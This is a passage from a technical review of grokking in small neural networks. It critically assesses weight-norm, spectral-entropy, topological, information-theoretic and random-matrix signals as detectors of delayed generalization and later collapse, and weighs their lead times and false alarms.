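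With cross-entropy loss, holding the weight norm 15% higher made the network take 3.4 times as long to grok. Truong then kept the higher norm and raised the temperature enough to return the logits to their original scale, which removed 83% of the added delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time to memorize the training pairs barely changed. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the scale of the logits explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, while the norm alone explained about 41%.

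Under cross-entropy, a high norm delays grokking mostly by making the logits large. The network then gives almost all the probability to the right answer on every training pair, so the loss produces only small weight updates. With squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so a high norm can't delay grokking this way. A 15% higher norm still lengthened the time to grok by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, for reasons Truong doesn't identify.

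The result also explains why the norm matters less in networks with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales activations to a standard size. Most weights there can grow or shrink without much effect on the output. When Truong and colleagues added LayerNorm to their attention network, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training-set sizes. The norm of the output matrix, which still sets the scale of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Clamping any one group of weights changed the delay by at most a factor of about two. A norm detector for such a network should therefore track the norm of the output matrix instead of the total norm.

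### Grokking while the norm rises

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a counterexample. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23, using squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm grew during training.

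Kumar and colleagues propose that the network starts in a "lazy" regime, where it fits the data while hardly changing its internal features, like the kernel methods described earlier, and only later enters a "rich" regime, where it learns useful features. Large initial weights make a network lazier, which would explain why Liu and colleagues could induce grokking by enlarging them. But multiplying the network's output by a large constant also makes it lazier, without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues varied this constant for a one-layer transformer like the mainline network, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. Small values eliminated the delay before generalization, and large values lengthened it.

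This is close to Truong's experiment, since dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as multiplying them by its inverse. Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate to match. Both sides of the dispute changed the delay by rescaling the output, without altering the norm, but they disagree about why the output's scale matters.

Kumar and colleagues' network differs from the mainline one, which limits how far their result applies to it. They trained on 90% of the pairs, leaving only about 53 for testing, and the mainline setup generalizes without a delay when it has that much data. The rising weight norm in their network proves that grokking doesn't require a falling one, but the fall could still matter in a network trained with strong weight decay.

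*When Data Falls Short* provides the second counterexample, which is closer to the mainline run. It trains a one-layer transformer with Adam and no weight decay, and the weight norm rises as the network generalizes. But the network learned arithmetic modulo 107 partly by imitating the output probabilities of a teacher, another network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without the teacher, training on 30% of the pairs with the same optimizer produced no grokking within 15,000 iterations. This is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking because the teacher's probabilities may well have supplied information that the student would otherwise have had to learn on its own.

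Truong and colleagues respond that the clamp results remove the contradiction. If a network can grok at whatever norm it is held at, grokking with a high or rising norm is not surprising. They claim that the norm controls the delay only where it sets the scale of the network's function, and they expect its influence to weaken under LayerNorm or under regularization that doesn't target the norm. They also cite Minegishi and colleagues, who found that a sparse network generalized faster than a dense one with the same norm, so the norm can't be the only influence.

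This answer is reasonable but untested without weight decay, the case that matters most. Truong and colleagues report no run without it, and Truong limits the follow-up's claims to training with it. Clamping the weight norm of Kumar and colleagues' network at its initial value would be a simple test. If growing weights slow grokking there too, the clamped network should generalize sooner than the unclamped one.

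### Controlling the delay and locating its end

The clamped runs show most clearly why the weight norm can control when the jump happens without being a reliable signal of it. In each run, the norm is constant once the clamp starts, so any detector based on changes in the norm misses the jump, whether it comes at step 1,492 or step 27,925.

In free runs with strong weight decay, the peak of the weight norm is a fairly good sign that memorization is ending. The norm peaked near step 340 in Truong and colleagues' network. This is soon after a nearly identical network in Truong's follow-up had fitted 99% of its training pairs, at about step 175. Whether the norm peaks depends on how the network starts, however. Manir and Rupa's networks began with norms several times higher than their norms at grokking, and the norms fell rapidly from the beginning, so there was no peak.

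The start of cleanup is harder to find. The mainline norm begins to fall faster near epoch 9,400, but Nanda and colleagues used that bend to help place the boundary. Kataria reports a steady decline without the bend. In Truong and colleagues' free runs, the norm fell only 1.5%, from 55.0 to 54.2, while test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%. The norm varies by about as much between training sets of different sizes, so even a threshold tuned to this setup could not date the jump in accuracy precisely.

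Without weight decay, a rule triggered by a falling norm misses the transition, as it would in both counterexamples. A rule triggered by a change of slope in either direction might detect it, but would need testing on runs with rising norms.

False alarms are also possible, because weight decay can shrink a network that has found no rule. The clamped network for addition modulo 31 had a norm well below its supposed critical value and still failed to generalize. In Kataria's sweep, 59 completed runs had not generalized after 150,000 steps. Their norm curves could show how often the fixed threshold and the ratio each give false alarms in free training.

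## Spectral, topological and information measures, and their false alarms

The weight-norm studies give no false-alarm rates. Wang and colleagues report one for their own statistic, and it makes their lead times look much less impressive. Most of the other newer measures, which summarize a network's activations, embeddings or weight matrices, have no reported false-alarm rate because researchers have mainly tracked them in runs that grok.

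### An alarm based on fitted dynamics

Wang and colleagues use a fitting error, the residual, as their statistic. Every two steps, they record the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarize these values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and join several consecutive summaries into one vector. Within each window of 500 steps, they fit the matrix that best maps each vector to the next, and use its ten leading components to reconstruct the whole window from its first vector. The residual is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the data.

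Suppose the output were a single number that went 8, 4, 2, 1. Halving at each step reproduces it exactly, so the residual is 0. If it went 8, 4, 2, 4 instead, the best-fitting multiplier would be 0.57, which gives 8, 4.6, 2.6, 1.5 and a residual of 0.26. A high residual means the outputs stopped following one steady trend, but it doesn't show what they changed to.

The networks are two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs, for at most 6,000 steps. With a weight decay of 1, test accuracy reaches 99% at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. With a weight decay of 2, it reaches 99% by about step 1,500, and Wang and colleagues exclude those runs because they generalize early.

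A "non-grokking" run is one that doesn't reach 99% within the 6,000 steps. Some networks without weight decay do reach it, but only after more than 500,000 steps. By step 6,000 their test accuracy already averages 33%, so some of the false alarms may be responses to slow but real progress.

The 12 non-grokking test runs are probably those with weight decays of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, since four seeds at each setting would make 12. If so, a statistic could separate grokking from non-grokking runs just by responding to weight decay. Wang and colleagues measure separation by the probability that a score ranks a random grokking run above a random non-grokking one, so 0.5 is chance. Their alarm score reaches 0.93 on the test runs. On another set of 22 runs, the total weight norm reaches 0.98, but the peak residual reaches only 0.41. The peak residual scores low because the residual rises highest in runs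 without weight decay, which is why the firing rule compares each run with its own baseline.

However, a statistic can rank runs well without having a usable threshold. Wang and colleagues also chose a threshold for each statistic on one group of seeds, aiming for false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs. On new seeds, the weight norm raised no alarms, while the residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps.

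### What a lead time is worth

The main rule's median lead of 1,068 steps is shorter than chance would produce. A detector that fired at a random one of the 6,000 steps in every run would fire before an onset at step 3,398 in 57% of grokking runs, with a median lead of about 1,700 steps in those runs. But it would also fire in every run that doesn't grok.

Five of the 17 test runs (29%) grokked. The main rule gave four early warnings and six false alarms, so 40% of those alarms were right. The looser rule, at five times the baseline, had a longer median lead of 1,774 steps, but only 5 of its 16 alarms (31%) came in runs that grokked. A run that set off the looser rule was therefore only slightly more likely to grok than any other test run picked at random.

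All these rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the main rule's detection rate and 21% to 79% for its false-alarm rate. The median lead excludes a grokking run in which the alarm came late, and including that run cuts the median to 574 steps. The published medians and intervals are consistent with alarms 2,426, 1,562, 574 and 142 steps before onset and 226 steps after it, which is too wide a spread to rely on the lead time for planning.

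Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the log-probabilities with logits or hidden activations, using four grokking runs. With log-probabilities, the detector raised alarms in all four runs, but before onset in only two, by 142 and 1,062 steps. With logits, it raised alarms in three runs, but never before onset, and with hidden activations it raised none. They quote a false-alarm rate of 0.50 alongside these leads, but that figure comes from the main test, and they did not measure the rate for this comparison.

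The shorter of those two leads, 142 steps, may not be a lead. A window's residual can be computed only after its 500 steps are over, so the lead could disappear depending on which step in the window is used to date the alarm. A detector based on the residual's peak would clearly lag onset, since with a weight decay of 1 the peak comes at about step 4,370, roughly a thousand steps later.

The residual seems to contain information that the weight norm lacks. When Wang and colleagues added the same relative noise to the weights at different times, accuracy deviated about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. Sorting the same runs by weight norm reversed the order. But halving the learning rate when the alarm fired did not reliably speed up grokking, and one run in ten then failed to grok.

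### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions a network's activations use. They feed 512 training examples through the network and record the 128 activations just before the output layer. The covariance matrix of these activations has 128 eigenvalues, each giving the variance along one direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_k, and the normalized spectral entropy is

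H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln 128.

H is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. If the variance were split equally among m directions, with none in the rest, H would be ln m / ln 128. The average entropy at the start of training, 0.78, corresponds to about 44 equally used directions, and 0.609 to about 19. A network that computes its answers from a few waves should need few directions, so the entropy should fall as the Fourier circuit takes over.

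The experiments use a one-layer transformer with the mainline width and a weight decay of 1, trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. All ten seeds grok, at step 14,360 on average. Truong and colleagues report that in every run the entropy falls below a critical value of 0.609 before test accuracy reaches 99%, by 1,020 steps on average.

Their choice of threshold makes this claim hard to accept. The value 0.609 is the average entropy at the step where the runs grok, so a detector that fires at 0.609 should have an average offset near zero. Across the ten seeds, the entropy at grokking ranges from 0.584 to 0.654. Since it falls steadily, a run that groks at 0.654 has not yet reached the threshold. Five further runs of the same setup illustrate the problem:

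| Grokking at step | Entropy at that step | Threshold of 0.609 |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.555 | Already crossed |
| 12,300 | 0.607 | Crossed at about the same time |
| 11,300 | 0.617 | Not yet crossed |
| 26,500 | 0.621 | Not yet crossed |
| 9,200 | 0.654 | Not yet crossed |

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which fires when the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five measurements, or 1,000 steps. That rule fired before grokking in all ten runs. But the lead is measured back from the point of 99% accuracy, so test accuracy may well have already been rising when the rule fired.

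The rule did less well on composing permutations of five objects, where it fired in time in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to how quickly those runs grokked, at step 4,380 on average. The entropy at grokking was also higher, at 0.655, so the rule would fire late if it used the threshold of 0.609 from addition. They suggest that the more complex task needs a higher threshold. They list the same threshold (0.589) and the same mean grokking time (21,560 steps) for subtraction and multiplication modulo 97, which may be a copying error.

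### Forecasts 8,800 steps ahead

The longest warnings come from a formula that converts the entropy into a forecast of the remaining training time:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.709, for example, the forecast is about 5,500 steps. Truong and colleagues date the warning to the first step where the forecast is within 20% of the true grokking time. By this definition, the warning came at least 8,800 steps before grokking in all ten seeds, and 12,370 steps before it on average.

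An observer could not have recognized these warnings during the run, because dating them requires the true grokking time. At the typical starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average length of a run. A constant forecast of step 14,360 that ignored the entropy would be within 20% of the true grokking time from the first step for any run that grokked between about steps 12,000 and 18,000, which includes two of the five runs in the table.

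The forecast error of about 4% applies just before grokking, when a forecast is least useful. For a single run, Truong and colleagues give a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps. They found that the distance from 0.609 predicted the remaining time much better than the weight norm did, but they did not test the simplest alternative predictor, the number of steps already trained.

### Entropy in runs that never grok

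Only a few of their runs fail to grok, and those runs give mixed evidence. In an experiment that mixed each example's activations with another's while controlling the weight norm, 28 of 30 networks grokked. The other two never crossed the threshold within 50,000 steps, so the measure correctly gave no alarm. A feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41 gave a clear false alarm. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

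Truong and colleagues conclude that an entropy collapse is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, and suggest that feedforward networks lack a built-in preference for Fourier features. But other groups' feedforward networks do grok on modular addition, so the training settings may have mattered more than the architecture. Truong and colleagues also propose abandoning a run if its entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for 30,000 steps. They claim that this rule identified every non-grokking feedforward setup, but it would not have flagged a network whose entropy fell to 0.15.

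A second measure separates the false alarm from the real transitions. Truong and colleagues calculated how closely the ten main directions of the activations match waves in a + b. In the transformers, this Fourier alignment rose from 0.12 at the start to about 0.62 at grokking, while in the feedforward network no match exceeded about 0.05. Before grokking, alignment and entropy had a correlation of −0.82, which they interpret as evidence that entropy falls as Fourier structure forms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation. Measuring Fourier alignment also requires knowing what kind of solution to look for, a requirement that using entropy was supposed to avoid.

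### Loops in the embedding

Persistent homology finds holes and loops in a cloud of points. It connects every pair of points closer than some distance, fills in any triangle whose three sides are all connected, and then gradually increases the distance. A loop appears when points link up around a gap and disappears when triangles fill the gap. Its persistence is the difference between the distances at which it appears and disappears, and loops with low persistence are usually noise. Four points at the corners of a unit square form a loop at distance 1, and the diagonals close it at distance 1.41, so its persistence is 0.41. With 197 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at 0.03 and disappears at about 1.7.

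Persistent homology suits modular addition because the learned embedding places numbers on circles. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied it to the embeddings of two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. At p = 197, the persistence of the longest-lived loop stays at about 0.08 throughout memorization and rises to 0.20–0.25 as the network generalizes. The rise comes around steps 15,000–20,000 when the network trains on 30% of the pairs, and around steps 35,000–45,000 when it trains on 20%. Feedforward networks show the same change. A threshold of 0.15 would probably separate memorization from generalization at p = 197, though Tang and colleagues don't propose one.

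Their own timing analysis shows that in the transformers, test accuracy changes first and the shape of the embedding follows about 1,000 steps later, although they describe the changes as coinciding with grokking. In the feedforward networks, the lag is close to zero. With checkpoints every 500 steps, a lag of 1,000 is only two measurements, but it fits the finding in *ExPLAIND* that the embedding gains influence late. As a detector, the loop would confirm a jump that test accuracy had already revealed, so it would mainly be useful where no test set is available.

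Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels to test networks that fail to generalize. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformers still grokked and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, they did not grok within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between the longest loop and test accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.08. The lower correlation doesn't by itself rule out false alarms, because nothing can correlate strongly with an accuracy that barely changes. The persistence curves are stronger evidence, since the rise in persistence also gets smaller as more labels are shuffled. This measure did better than Mehendale and Chopra's wave-based embedding signal, which fired in all seven of their failed runs.

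The same study tracked local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the points near an activation spread into. It rose to about 20–25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 at grokking. The initial rise could help detect memorization, which can't be detected from the loops. On handwritten digits, a task with no circular structure, loop persistence grew slowly without a sharp transition, so it probably won't work as a general alarm.

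### Synergy between neurons

Synergy is information that several variables provide together but not separately. For example, if a third value records whether two coin flips match, any two of the three values are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Redundancy is the opposite, as with three copies of one coin flip. The numbers a, b and a + b (mod p) are related in the same way as the two flips and the value that records whether they match, so it is reasonable to look for synergy in a network that learns to add.

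Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, use a quantity called O-information:

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)],

where Z is a set of n variables and H is now the information entropy. For the coins and their match, Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. For three copies of a coin, it is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 bit. Negative values mean that synergy dominates, and positive values mean redundancy.

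Clauw and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. They group the neurons into ten clusters, calculate Ω for every combination of clusters, and take the lowest value as the network's synergy. Synergy peaks early and the network later groks with weight decays of 0.1 and 2, but with weight decays of 10 and 50, synergy stays lower and the network never groks. They suggest that an early peak can predict whether a run will grok, but say that this needs more experiments and statistical tests.

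The failed runs used weight decay at least five times as strong as any successful run, so their low synergy may reflect the strong decay rather than the network's chances of grokking. A second comparison used no weight decay and varied the size of the initial weights. The network that grokked again had a peak in synergy, while the others lost synergy quickly. In both comparisons, an observer could have guessed the outcome from the settings. A fairer test would compare runs with the same settings, some of which grok and some of which don't.

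Clauw and colleagues also give no firing rule. Their plots rescale synergy between 0 and 1, which could require knowing the whole curve in advance. At a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rises early, falls, and rises again before the network generalizes. They divide this run into five phases and attribute the first peak to the network combining features in a way that didn't yet produce a general solution. A detector that fired at that peak might correctly predict that the run would grok, but it would be a poor guide to when.

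### A late loss of generalization

A network can also lose its ability to generalize after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training a small transformer on modular addition long after it first generalized. Test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed near perfect. They call this "anti-grokking" and also found it in a three-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps. Anti-grokking differs from the ungrokking described earlier because the training set stays the same.

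On the digits, test accuracy fell to about 50%, well above the 10% that guessing would give, so their abstract overstates the drop when it says accuracy fell back to chance in both networks. The decline is still a real transition, but it doesn't fit into memorization, circuit formation or cleanup. The mainline run ended during its stable final phase, so a detector validated only on that run might miss a later collapse or mistake it for memorization, since both combine high training accuracy with poor test accuracy.

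Prakash and Martin detect the collapse from the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, and compare them with the range that random-matrix theory predicts for independent random entries. If the entries have variance 1 and N is at least M, nearly all the eigenvalues should lie between (1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))². For a 512 × 128 matrix, this range is 0.25 to 2.25. They call any eigenvalue well above the upper edge a "correlation trap".

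Shuffling destroys every pattern in the matrix, so a trap can come only from the values of the entries. In the 512 × 128 example, a mean entry more than about 6% of a standard deviation from zero would be enough to cause one, as would a single entry about 16 standard deviations in size. A histogram of the weights might therefore reveal the same problem with less computation.

In the digit network, Prakash and Martin found no traps before the collapse phase, with or without weight decay. By the end of training without weight decay, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. With weight decay, there were fewer traps and accuracy fell less. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the same pattern for modular addition and for a GPT-2-style language model that learned to combine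 facts. Trap counts stay low while test accuracy improves and rise as it declines, so they mark the collapse itself and give little or no advance warning.

Their second signal, the exponent α of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled weights, transfers less well. In both networks, α is near 2 around peak generalization. During the collapse, it falls below 2 in the digit network but rises in the modular addition transformer, to 3.1 in one example, so a rule that fires when α drops below 2 would miss the transformer's collapse. Prakash and Martin also compared the weight norm and three other measures with their own, only on the digits, and found that none clearly marked the collapse.

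Traps can also give false alarms, because some of them are harmless. To tell harmless traps from harmful ones, Prakash and Martin feed random inputs through the network and measure how much removing a trap changes the network's outputs. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but nobody can tell whether these are correct detections without the models' training histories.

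Restricted and excluded loss could help explain the collapse in the modular addition network. If restricted loss stayed low while test accuracy fell, the Fourier circuit would still be intact, and new noise would be overwhelming its output. If restricted loss rose instead, the network would be losing the circuit, as Prakash and Martin imply when they call the collapse "catastrophic forgetting".
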